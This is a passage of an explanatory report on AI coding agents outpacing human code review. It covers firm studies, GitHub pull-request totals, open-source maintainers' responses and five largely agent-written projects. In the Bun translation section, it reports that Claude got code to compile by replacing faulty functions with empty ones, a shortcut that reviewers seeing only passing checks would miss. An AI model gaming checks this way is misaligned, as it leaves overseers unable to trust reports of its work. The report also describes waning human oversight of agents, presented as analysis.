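| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Resolved issues are the closest measure of finished software here, because teams mark an issue as resolved once the code is in use. As on GitHub, finished work grew much less than the amount of code.

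The effects seem to be growing. In the August version of the paper, with data up to March 2026, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The increase in resolved issues wasn't significant, and the data ruled out an increase above 12%, which is less than the November estimate. Better agents probably explain some of the difference, but the sample also changed, from 718 firms to 655. For the assistants that came before agents, the August estimates were increases of 12% in lines of code and 5% in pull requests, neither significant.

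According to Woodruff, a change waits 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and active review then takes 58.5% longer. "Active review" must mostly mean calendar time, including days when the reviewer is waiting for the author to reply. If it meant hours of work, total review labour would have more than doubled (1.357 × 1.585 = 2.15), but it rose by only 43.4%. Since the number of pull requests grew by 35.7%, the work on each one rose by only about 6%.

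Review labour also grew almost exactly as fast as lines of code, so reviewers spent about as much time per line as before. At the company with the doubling target, by contrast, substantive review declined. The size of the increase most likely explains the difference. A firm can find 43% more review time by moving people from coding, but the company with the doubling target had 3.1 times as many pull requests.

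If engineers put all the coding time they saved into review, the two labour figures imply that review took up about a third of their combined coding and review time before agents, and about half afterwards. A third is a lot compared with Google's 3.2 hours a week in 2016. A 43.4% increase from 3.2 hours comes to only 4.6 hours, which would have left engineers plenty of saved time for other work. The labour figures are estimates, since GitHub doesn't log reading time.

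Longer waits don't prove that the review load has passed 1. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer and changes arriving at random, the average wait is proportional to L / (1 − L), where L is the load. When L rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the wait grows by about 60%, although the reviewer still gets through everything. Firms should therefore notice delays well before they have to let changes through unread.

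Longer waits alone can't explain why resolved issues grew less than pull requests. If every change takes three days to get through review instead of two, the firm still finishes as many changes a week once the extra day has passed. Output only stays behind if the backlog keeps growing, if reviewers reject or send back more work, or if the extra pull requests are worth less. Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, which supports the second explanation. Growth in output could also be hidden if issues had become bigger, so they had a program predict how long each issue should take, and the average prediction didn't change.

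Woodruff sees the gap as a sign that reviewers are catching bad code and sending it back. Two days earlier, he had published an essay claiming that most teams rubber-stamp AI-written code and that more of what they ship breaks. He withdrew both claims after reading the paper. The bug reports partly support him, since the number per developer stayed flat while pull requests rose by more than a third. But he points out that counting bug reports in Jira doesn't measure serious failures. One engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed said AI-written code had caused outages, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve such code. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may also be better disciplined than most.

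### Why reviewers are hard to add

People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. A firm's review capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of its software, which can be very few even at a large company. Suppose three of a firm's hundred engineers know the billing system. If agents double the number of changes to billing, those three have twice as much to review, and the other 97 can't help much at first. The earlier Microsoft finding was that newcomers to a piece of code make half as many useful comments as people reviewing it for the third time. This suggests that the firm could train more reviewers in weeks or months, but the three experts would have to do much of the teaching.

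AI agents may also reduce the supply of such people. Engineers have mostly come to know code by writing it. If agents write most of the billing system's new code, fewer people will learn it that way, and review will become the main way to do so. This would take years to show up, so data that end in August 2026 can't rule it out.

People are still needed for code review despite automation. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. Lack of use doesn't explain this, since 82% of the 2,590 respondents in the survey by Newman and colleagues had used AI for review themselves, and 93% had seen an AI reviewer comment on pull requests they were reviewing. The survey still found no sign that using AI removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume.

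Demirer told MIT Sloan, his business school, that AI tools can clear up slow processes that aren't "defined by technical or institutional knowledge". Code review depends on both. An AI reviewer can read all of the code, but it may have no record that a strange-looking rule exists because one large customer insisted on it.

### Two projections to 2031

Chen and Stratton also use their model to simulate the next five years. If review stays at its current pace while AI keeps making coding faster, software output is 57.8% higher by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to 4.4 times its starting level. Output grows by about 10% a year on average in the first scenario and about 35% in the second.

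Output levels off in the first scenario for the same reason that Y stops rising at 1.26 in the earlier example. Once code is plentiful, only review limits how much a firm can finish, and extra code waits for review.

Neither scenario is a forecast. The first is probably too pessimistic, because automated review is already improving quickly. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the best model from July 2026 found about 50% more bugs than the best one from February. The second requires review to keep up with coding for five years, but so far it has fallen behind, with approval taking longer at firms that use agents. Finding bugs is also only part of what slows reviewers down. They have to understand the change and decide whether it is a good idea, and someone has to take responsibility for it.

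The gap between the two numbers gives managers a strong reason to speed up review, and Woodruff worries about how they will do it. A firm can shorten approval times with smaller changes and better tests, but also by approving more changes automatically or setting a target that reviewers meet by reading less. The average approval time would fall either way, and the firm might not find out for months whether reviews had become less thorough. To tell, it would have to track how many changes people reviewed and how closely, as He and colleagues did at the company with the target.

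### Evidence that the slowdown isn't universal

In open-source projects, Awan (2026) found almost the reverse of Chen and Stratton's result. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Awan therefore concludes that agents weren't the cause.

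That conclusion may be too strong, because developers in the comparison group could have used AI privately even though agents left no visible trace in their repositories. Demirer and colleagues looked for their comparison group a year earlier because of this problem. AI use was common. According to *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*, the analytics company DX found that 92.6% of 121,000 developers used AI coding tools at least once a month. If the comparison group was using AI too, AI could have changed reviews in both groups, and the study would find no difference between them. The study does show that the arrival of agents in a project made little further difference to how people there reviewed code.

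Awan also found that pull request descriptions grew 76.8% longer after developers adopted agents, by far the largest effect in the study. Newman's respondents, however, more often reported that authors now fail to explain their changes than that they explain them better. These findings could both be true, because an agent can write a long description of what a change does without explaining why anyone wanted it.

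When Jellyfish announced an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it reported that pull requests were moving faster and that cycle times, the total time from starting a piece of work to finishing it, were falling. The later paper, however, found that approvals took much longer. Both can be true if AI saves more time in writing a change than it adds in review. Alternatively, the early data may mostly have reflected assistants, which added little code.

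### What the vendors measured

Companies that sell tools to software teams have published most of the other figures on review. The most often repeated, that AI makes review take 91% longer, comes from *The AI Productivity Paradox*, a 2025 report by Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. The report used data from more than 10,000 developers and found that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer review times. This is a correlation, and heavy users of AI may differ from other teams in ways that also affect review, such as working on newer products or growing faster. People who quote the figure often leave out the 98% increase in pull requests, which makes it sound as if reviewers needed almost twice as long to read each AI-written change. Much of the extra time could be waiting caused by the larger number of changes.

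Chen and Stratton's 56.1% is the better estimate because they compare firms before and after adoption. Both figures show that review slows down, and the larger slowdown accompanies the larger increase in pull requests.

More recent figures are far more dramatic. Refactoring's *acceleration whiplash*, from a newsletter for software engineers, reports that lead time, the time a piece of work takes to get from start to finish, rose by 480%, while the number of deployments per week fell by 12%. It explains the rise with a standard formula:

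Lead time = work in progress / throughput

With throughput at 0.88 times its old level and lead time at 5.8 times, there must be about 5.1 times as much unfinished work as before. That is possible if agents let everyone start many more tasks than they finish. But the newsletter also reports that waiting time between steps rose by 80% on average. If every step took 80% longer, the whole process would take 80% longer too, not 480%. The figures are consistent only if one long step slowed down far more than the others. That step might be review, which the newsletter names as the bottleneck. Even so, the 480% shouldn't be treated as typical of the industry.

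CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code, analysed 28 million workflows, the automated runs that check a change. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the number of runs rose by 59%, but that for the median team, runs on the main code, where changes go after review, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years.

This fits the pattern of much more code and little more finished software. But a change that fails its automatic tests usually goes back to its author before a colleague reviews it, so some of the lost output may be due to faulty code rather than a shortage of reviewers. Refactoring reports that DORA found a weaker version of the same trend in its latest survey.

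*Agentic Code Review* cites data from GitClear, another analytics company, in which AI users produced roughly four times as much code but only about 12% more of what GitClear counts as delivered value. Bill Harding of GitClear attributes part of the 12% to the fact that stronger developers are more likely to use AI. The essay concludes that people still have to review four times as much code for a tenth more value. That conclusion goes too far because, as the GitHub study showed, the amount of code can grow much faster than the number of changes reviewers receive. At Chen and Stratton's firms, the two grew at nearly the same rate, and neither came close to quadrupling.

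All of these sellers benefit from the idea that review is a bottleneck. Jellyfish, Faros AI and GitClear sell ways to find where work gets stuck, and CircleCI sells automated checks. GitHub sells an AI reviewer that, by the essay's figures, has done over 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year. The agreement between their reports is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It helps that Chen and Stratton, who don't sell any of these products, reached a similar conclusion, although they used data from one of the sellers. *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed*, an overview of the evidence, lists three other possible bottlenecks besides review: test coverage, shared environments for trying out software, and uncertainty over who is responsible for which code.

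Asking developers whether review has become slower isn't a good substitute for these records. In METR's experiment, AI slowed developers down, but they believed it had made them 20% faster. Reviewers could be just as wrong about their own speed, including the 68% of Newman's respondents who thought AI had sped up their reviewing. Reviewers can better judge whether changes are piling up, because they can see the queue.

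## Open-source projects on GitHub: agent contributions and volunteer reviewers

The firms that Chen and Stratton studied made time for more review by having engineers spend less time coding. Open-source projects can rarely do the same, because anyone can propose a change and the maintainers, who decide what to merge, are often volunteers working in their spare time. AI agents help outside contributors write more changes without giving maintainers more time to review them.

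### GitHub's totals

The best-known growth figure comes from Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer. Claw Times quotes him as saying that GitHub had 1 billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by spring 2026, on pace for 14 billion that year, or 14 times the 2025 total.

GitHub's later figures don't support Daigle's comparison of 1 billion commits with 14 billion. The 1 billion matches GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report for 2025, which counted nearly 1 billion commits. That report covered September 2024 to August 2025, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. The next edition, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), evidently defines commits much more broadly. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives that edition's total for the previous year as 12.9 billion, about 13 times the old figure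 for almost the same months. GitHub had used the term "commit" loosely before. Its *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* calls the same 986 million events both commits and pushes, although a push is an upload that can contain many commits. Daigle's 14 billion is only slightly above the revised figure for 2025, so he was probably comparing totals counted in two different ways.

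The newer figures show a smaller but still very large increase.

| 12 months to | Commits | Merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | under 11.5 billion | 402 million |
| September 2025 | 12.9 billion | about 520 million |
| September 2026 | 34.3 billion | 1.3 billion |

The 520 million is approximated from the 2025 report's average of 43.2 million merges a month up to August. Merged pull requests therefore grew 3.2-fold in two years, mostly in the second. The first row begins in October 2023, the earliest month these figures cover. Developer counts go back further. Panto, a software vendor, puts GitHub's users at over 100 million in 2023 and over 180 million in late 2025, though many of those accounts belong to people who never review anything.

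Activity on GitHub grew fastest at the end of this period. GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). A new traffic peak had caused an outage in August (Campbell, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, 2026). GitHub added 4 million processor cores over the year (Tom's Hardware, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*).

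Agents opened 17% of GitHub's pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September. They opened 110 million that September, about six times as many as in March. The Information had earlier reported roughly 4 million agent pull requests for September 2025, so the number may have grown more than 25-fold in a year, if both sources detect agents in the same way.

GitHub counts only the agents it can detect and calls its figure a minimum, and it seems to miss a lot of agent use. If the 110 million pull requests from detected agents in September were over 40% of the total, up to 165 million came from people without a detected agent, compared with about 90 million in March. Those people could have increased their output that much in six months without AI, but it seems more likely that many of them were using it too.

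### Why commits overstate the work for reviewers

In the year to September 2026, monthly commits grew about sixfold while merged pull requests grew fourfold, according to Tom's Hardware. Commits may have grown faster partly because agents save their work more often. If an agent makes 20 commits while fixing a bug, the reviewer still reads one finished change.

Most commits probably never go through review. There were 26 commits for every merged pull request in the latest year, far more than an ordinary pull request contains. Commits made outside pull requests include work that people save directly to their own projects and files that programs upload automatically. *GitHub Language Trends*, by the developer guenhter, has to remove a long list of such activity to measure what programmers do. It excludes accounts with more than 1,000 events in a month, and it ignores pushes to any project that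 receives more than 100 pushes a month, because these often come from programs that collect data or update dashboards.

Pull requests are a better measure, though still a rough one. About 87% of those started by agents change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others, so agent pull requests may take longer to review. The count of merged pull requests also leaves out those that maintainers read and rejected. GitHub's totals generally include private projects, where paid employees do the reviewing.

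### How researchers identify agents

Researchers studying who reviews agents' work have mostly used AIDev, a public dataset. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, built it by searching GitHub for the marks that five agents leave. Codex, for example, starts its branch names with "codex/", Devin has its own account, and Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author.

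The first version of the dataset contained 456,535 pull requests up to 22 June 2025. Codex had written 90% of them, although OpenAI had released it only five weeks earlier. Claude Code accounted for 1,509, which is probably far too low because the search finds only pull requests whose text includes the co-author line.

Only 7,122 of the pull requests, or 1.6%, were in projects with at least 500 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users, a rough sign of popularity). Many of the others were probably in small projects where the person running the agent was also the only possible reviewer. The total number of agent pull requests is therefore a poor measure of the burden on volunteers. But one contributor can now create a lot of work for volunteer reviewers. Li and colleagues found a developer who submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, compared with 176 in three years without one. At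 the 39 minutes per change implied by Google's old medians, reviewing those 164 pull requests would take more than 100 hours.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in projects with at least 100 stars, out of about 932,000 in a later version of AIDev.

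| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |
| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |

People left a recorded review on 5,350 of the pull requests, or 15.9%. The shares here are calculated from the counts because the paper's text gives a wrong percentage. It states that both people and agents reviewed 40.34% of the reviewed pull requests, but 4,034 out of 12,975 is 31.1%.

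Duma and colleagues warn that maintainers may read a change without leaving any trace. They also count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it. Their 16% is therefore more comparable to the share with substantive human review, which fell to 21% at the company with the doubling target, than to that company's 68% review coverage.

Whether a person reviews a pull request seems to depend much more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote the code, so the low figure doesn't mean that maintainers neglect agents in particular. In projects where the researchers had pull requests from both, human reviewers took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's. Subtracting those projects from the total leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, of which people reviewed only 10.2%.

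People took part in reviewing agents' and humans' pull requests equally often, but they commented differently. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on other people's. Excluding these and other commands to automated tools, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. Many of the remaining comments were only "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". The study didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so the agents' work may have needed less discussion.

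Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written pull requests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving one. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The two results are hard to compare because the survey didn't track what respondents did. A strict reviewer might also close a doubtful pull request without writing anything.

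### Merges within a minute

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent pull requests merged less than a minute after opening. The median one changed 68 lines, which would take 10 to 20 minutes to review at 200 to 400 lines an hour, so nobody could have reviewed these changes carefully between opening and merging.

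When a pull request is merged instantly, someone could still have read the code before opening it. Nearly all the instant merges came from Codex, at 42.9% of its pull requests, compared with 0.1% for GitHub's Copilot. The gap probably reflects how the tools work, since developers' habits can hardly differ that much between two similar tools. Codex shows a developer the finished code before she opens the pull request, whereas Copilot opens a draft before writing the code. An instant merge may therefore follow careful reading or none, and GitHub's dates don't show which.

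The same paper tested whether maintainers could predict which agent pull requests would take the most effort, defined as the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. It used a model trained on facts available at the start, such as the number of changed lines, the file types and the length of the description. If maintainers examined only the 20% of pull requests that the model ranked highest, they would catch 69% of the high-effort ones, compared with 20% if they chose at random.

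Much of the model's accuracy comes from pull request size. On later pull requests, the model ranked one that took a lot of review effort above an ordinary one 96% of the time, and ranking by the number of changed lines alone did so 93% of the time. The model's advantage was larger in projects it wasn't trained on, where it scored 83%, compared with 65% for size alone.

Maintainers could use such a model to decide when to set aside more time for review, but skipping the other 80% would be risky. The model predicts how much discussion a change will cause, not whether it contains a bug. A three-line change with a security hole may draw no comments. The paper also warns of "ghosting", where an agent's pull request makes no further progress after a person has given feedback, but this happened in only 3.8% of the cases with human feedback.

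### Longer conversations about AI-written code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds when they review AI-written code. The study analysed 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects from 2022 to November 2025.

A round is one comment by anyone. Conversations in which people reviewed human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase for AI-written code means about 1.97, or one extra comment in every five conversations. In two thirds of the conversations about AI-written code, the agent commented after the reviewer, so agents may have written much of the extra text. The result therefore doesn't show that people spent 11.8% more time reviewing. It is also based on only 6,519 conversations about agents' code.

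The conversations differ more in outcome than in length. When people commented on human-written code, 47.6% of the conversations led to a related change without any further exchange with an AI, compared with 17.5% for agent-written code. Some of the remaining conversations led to changes later, but others wasted the reviewer's time. In one, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests.

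Reviewers also asked agents fewer questions. Requests to explain the code or its purpose made up 17% of comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on human-written code. Such questions help spread knowledge of a project, so asking fewer of them may be a loss even where the code is fine.

### How maintainers limit contributions

If maintainers can't spend more time reviewing, they can accept fewer changes for review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

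Ghostty, a terminal program, began requiring contributors to disclose AI use in August 2025. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, was willing to coach inexperienced people through a poor first attempt, but saw no point in making the same effort for an AI system. Disclosure helps maintainers decide where to spend their time if contributors are honest, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of pull requests.

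The Pi project reduces the number of pull requests its maintainers have to review by automatically closing those from people they don't already trust. The drawing software project tldraw went further in January 2026, announcing that it would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, argued that if writing the code has become the easy part, a project gains little from having a stranger do it. Projects such as curl have faced similarly large numbers of security reports.

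GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* welcomes a one-quarter rise of 16% in "outbound collaboration", which counts the pushes and pull requests that developers send to public projects in other economies. The measure includes pull requests that nobody reads.

Ruiz's argument is strong if a project only wants code. Rahman and colleagues cite older research which found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular projects but wrote under 2% of the commits, so a project that shuts out casual contributors loses little code in the short term.

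A project that accepts contributions only from trusted people may lose its future reviewers. Volunteers usually earn a maintainer's trust by contributing, so the rule leaves newcomers with few ways to start. Rejection can also discourage them. About 30% of contributors who had pull requests rejected said the experience put them off. Another study in the same summary followed 294 projects and estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. The drop could reflect worse submissions, stricter maintainers or both.

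Some of the newcomers these rules exclude will also have used AI well. In the survey, reviewers of newcomers' AI-written work cared more about whether the newcomer explained the change and answered questions than about the newcomer's past record. A rule based on explanations and answers would be fairer than one based on reputation, but someone would have to read the pull request to apply it, which is the work the maintainers were trying to avoid.

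### GitHub's automated reviews

GitHub has responded to the extra volume by automating review. It released Copilot code review to all paying users in April 2025, after more than 1 million developers had tried it in a preview lasting just over a month, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025). Thurrott's *GitHub Copilot Has Over 15 Million Users* reports that the tool had handled over 8 million pull requests by the end of April. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the total had reached 60 million by March 2026, and that Copilot was doing more than one in five reviews on GitHub.

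Copilot does one in five reviews, but it reviews a much smaller share of pull requests because so many get no review. Developers merged more than 500 million pull requests over roughly the same year, so Copilot could have reviewed at most about one in nine. Agents opened 110 million in September 2026 alone, nearly twice as many as Copilot had reviewed in its first year.

In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, AI reviewers, including Copilot, made 88,011 specific suggestions for new code, and developers adopted 16.6% of them. People made 25,673, and developers adopted 56.5%. AI reviewers therefore contributed about 14,600 adopted suggestions, roughly as many as the 14,500 from people, which is a substantial contribution for a volunteer project. But they also made about 73,400 suggestions that developers didn't use, compared with 11,200 from people. Developers seem to ignore many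 of the unused AI suggestions, since more than 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended without a reply.

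## AI agents and model services: words produced against human reading time

The pull requests that reach a reviewer are a small part of what an agent writes. The agent also writes plans, commands, drafts it later replaces, and reasoning about what to try next.

### One agent and one reader

A model that generates 60 tokens a second produces 2,700 words a minute, assuming three quarters of a word per token. This is about 11 times as fast as adults read. Some models may be much faster. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, a private analysis of one of the projects described below, assumes 150 tokens a second, which is 28 times reading speed.

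Agents don't sustain these speeds, because they spend much of their time waiting for tests and other tools. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude generated 140 million tokens in two weeks while writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. If they ran day and night, each copy averaged about 7 tokens a second, or 325 words a minute, which a fast reader could nearly follow. Keeping up with all 16 would have taken 22 people reading around the clock.

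People needed to read very little of this text. The agents generated 105 million words, but the finished compiler had 100,000 lines, or about a million words at a generous ten words a line, so only about 1% of the output ended up in the product. Reading all the output would take more than 7,000 hours, while reviewing the compiler's code would take 250 to 500 hours at the careful speeds of 200 to 400 lines an hour.

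A reviewer needs the finished change, its purpose and some evidence that it works. She also needs to know where the agent took shortcuts, which is harder to find out. When Claude translated the software project Bun into another programming language, it got some parts to compile by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. A reviewer who saw only the compiler's report would have missed the problem. One remedy is for the agent to summarise its own work. In an experiment at Cursor, which makes the coding tool, each agent finished its task by writing a note on what it had done, where it had deviated from the plan and any concerns about the work. Other agents read these notes, but a person could use them too, as long as the agent reports its shortcuts honestly.

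Agents also work for longer before anyone checks their output. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report in *The Customer Is the Builder* that the length of test tasks leading agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. Task length is measured by how long people need to do the task. At OpenAI, single runs of the company's Codex agent regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep. Even at the compiler project's 7 tokens a second, a six-hour run would produce more than 110,000 words, which would take about eight hours to read.

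### Five projects written mostly by agents

Several companies have published accounts of whole programs that agents wrote. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product whose engineers wrote none of the code by hand. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes an experiment at Cursor in which agents built a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. The largest of these programs is Craft, a suite of 12 applications that Malo and colleagues studied as a case of rapid reimplementation with agents.

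| Project | Lines of code | Time | People | Cost of the model | Hours for a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's product | about 1 million | 5 months | 3, later 7 | not published | 2,500–5,000 |
| C compiler | 100,000 | 2 weeks | 1 | just under $20,000 | 250–500 |
| Cursor's browser | over 1 million | about a week | none once it was running | not published | at least 2,500–5,000 |
| Bun in Rust | over 1 million | 11 days | mainly 1 | about $165,000 | at least 2,500–5,000 |
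| Craft | 2.6 million | 12 days | many | not published | 6,600–13,200 |

The line counts don't all cover the same things. OpenAI's million lines include documentation and internal tools. At least 61% of Craft's commits are credited to AI, but the exact share is unknown, so people may have written a good part of the code. The cost of the Bun project is Sumner's estimate at list prices, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Bun's team works for Anthropic and didn't have to pay it.

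None of the teams could have reviewed everything in the time they took. At OpenAI, the average pull request was about 670 lines, and each engineer merged 3.5 a day. Reviewing that much code carefully would take each engineer 6 to 12 hours a day, leaving little or no time for other work. At the peak of the Bun project, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute. Reviewing the code as fast as it was written would have taken 195 to 390 people.

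A full review would also have cost more than generating the code. Model charges were about 20 cents a line for the compiler and 16 cents for Bun. Assuming a reviewer costs $100 an hour, careful reading costs 25 to 50 cents a line.

### What people checked instead

Carlini relied on tests for the compiler and put most of his effort into designing them, because unsupervised agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are faulty. He could also compare it with GCC, an established compiler. When the agents got stuck on Linux, he compiled most of its files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, so any failure had to come from the files Claude's compiler had handled. The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build Linux for three types of processor. But the programs it compiled were slower than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off, and adding new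 features to the compiler often broke old ones.

The compiler expert Chris Lattner later read the code and, according to Willison, compared it to a competent textbook implementation. An expert can judge a program's design this way without checking every line, but will miss bugs. Carlini, who used to break into companies' software professionally to test its security, wrote that programmers "deploying software they've never personally verified is a real concern".

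Sumner had a similar advantage with Bun. Its existing tests make about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice.

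Sumner himself read the translation guide and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then mostly watched the agents' output for recurring mistakes. When he found one, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. To stop the empty functions, for example, he told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* counted 88 of the project's 6,502 commits as coming from his own computer.

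The translated Bun has been part of Claude Code since 17 June 2026, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". This is good evidence that tests and automated review can replace a full human review for this kind of work. But both projects had an existing program that defined the correct behavior. Tests can't determine what a new product should do, so someone building one has to decide.

OpenAI's team had no such reference. Its engineers chose the priorities, turned users' feedback into criteria for the software, and checked the results. Programs enforced rules about how parts of the code could depend on each other, and agents did almost all of the code review. People could review pull requests but didn't have to. Lopopolo says people's capacity to check the product's quality then became the bottleneck, so the team enabled Codex to operate the application, read its logs, and record videos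 of a bug before and after the fix.

For a while the engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. They couldn't keep up with the output, so they wrote down their standards and had agents look for violations in the background. People can review most of the resulting fixes in under a minute. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, but Lopopolo says nobody yet knows whether the design of such a codebase will hold up over years.

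The browser experiment had the least checking of all. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, with no human intervention once the system had started. At that rate, looking at each commit for just one minute would have taken 17 people. In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin gave a higher rate of thousands of commits an hour, with about 2,000 agents running at once. Cursor removed an agent that checked all work before it joined the main code, because that agent was holding up hundreds of others. It also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, since one typo could stall the whole system.

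These choices made sense for a research project that Cursor never meant outsiders to use. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said only that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Cursor was more careful with its own product. Agents spent three weeks moving the product's code to a different framework, adding 266,000 lines, and the result passed the company's automated checks. Lin still wrote that it "needs careful review". Reviewing the added lines would take 665 to 1,330 hours at the usual speeds.

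OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor all sell the tools they describe, and they are more likely to publish successes than failures. Craft comes from an outside study, but its reliability is the least certain. Malo and colleagues call the applications early versions and say nobody has verified how complete or dependable they are.

### Google's 32 billion tokens a minute

Model providers publish much larger totals. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) collects Google's quarterly figures for the tokens its models process through APIs for other companies' software.

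| Quarter | Tokens a minute |
|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion |
| Q4 2025 | over 10 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion |

The total grew about 4.6-fold in a year. Rijo's series begins in the third quarter of 2025, so it can't show the growth since 2023.

The latest figure works out to about 24 billion words a minute. At 238 words a minute, about 100 million people would have to read nonstop to keep up, or over 400 million working 40 hours a week. A year earlier, keeping up would have taken 22 million people reading nonstop.

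But the total includes both input, the text that customers send to the models, and output, the text that the models write. In coding, most tokens are input. An agent sends the model its instructions, the relevant files and the conversation so far, then sends most of this again at each step. Providers cache (store) the repeated part and charge less for it, but the same file can still count dozens of times in a token total.

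Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that output makes up about 10% of the tokens used by the coding tool Cursor when cached input is excluded, and 0.6% when it is included. The Bun project had almost the same split, with 690 million output tokens, 5.9 billion new input tokens and 72 billion cached input tokens.

| Source of the output share | Output share | People needed to read Google's output without pause |
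|---|---|---|
| Cursor or Bun, without cached input | about 10% | 10 million |
| C compiler | 6.5% | 6.6 million |
| Bun, with cached input | 0.9% | 890,000 |
| Cursor, with cached input | 0.6% | 600,000 |

The estimate therefore falls from 100 million to between 600,000 and 10 million, depending mostly on whether Google's total includes cached input. The true number could also lie outside this range, because many customers use the models for other tasks, with different shares of output. A short question may get a page in reply, which raises the output share, while a program that sorts emails lowers it by sending whole messages and getting back one word for each.

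Most of the output doesn't need a reader either. In the compiler and Bun projects, only 1% to 2% of the output ended up in the finished code. If the same were true for all of Google's customers, reading the finished output would take 100,000 to 200,000 people instead of 10 million, and careful code review would take about four to seven times as many. Two coding projects are far too little evidence for an estimate of the whole service, but they show that the first calculation can greatly overstate the need for readers.

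The growth rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. Agents that take more steps per task reread more text, so token counts can grow much faster than finished work, as they did at the company with the doubling target.

### How often people approve what agents do

A person can also supervise an agent by approving each action, such as a command, before it runs, but this soon becomes impractical. Cursor's browser agents made 10 million tool calls in a week. Approving them at five seconds each would have taken 13,900 hours, or a working week for about 350 people. Carlini ran his agents with permission requests switched off.

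In everyday work, people have also stopped approving many changes. According to Gergely, the share of changes that Cursor's agents committed without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% within a month in 2026, around the time two stronger models came out. Cursor's report counts changes, and a few heavy users could account for many of them, so the figure may not mean that 40% of developers no longer check the code, which is how Gergely describes it. Developers may also read the code later, when it becomes a pull request.

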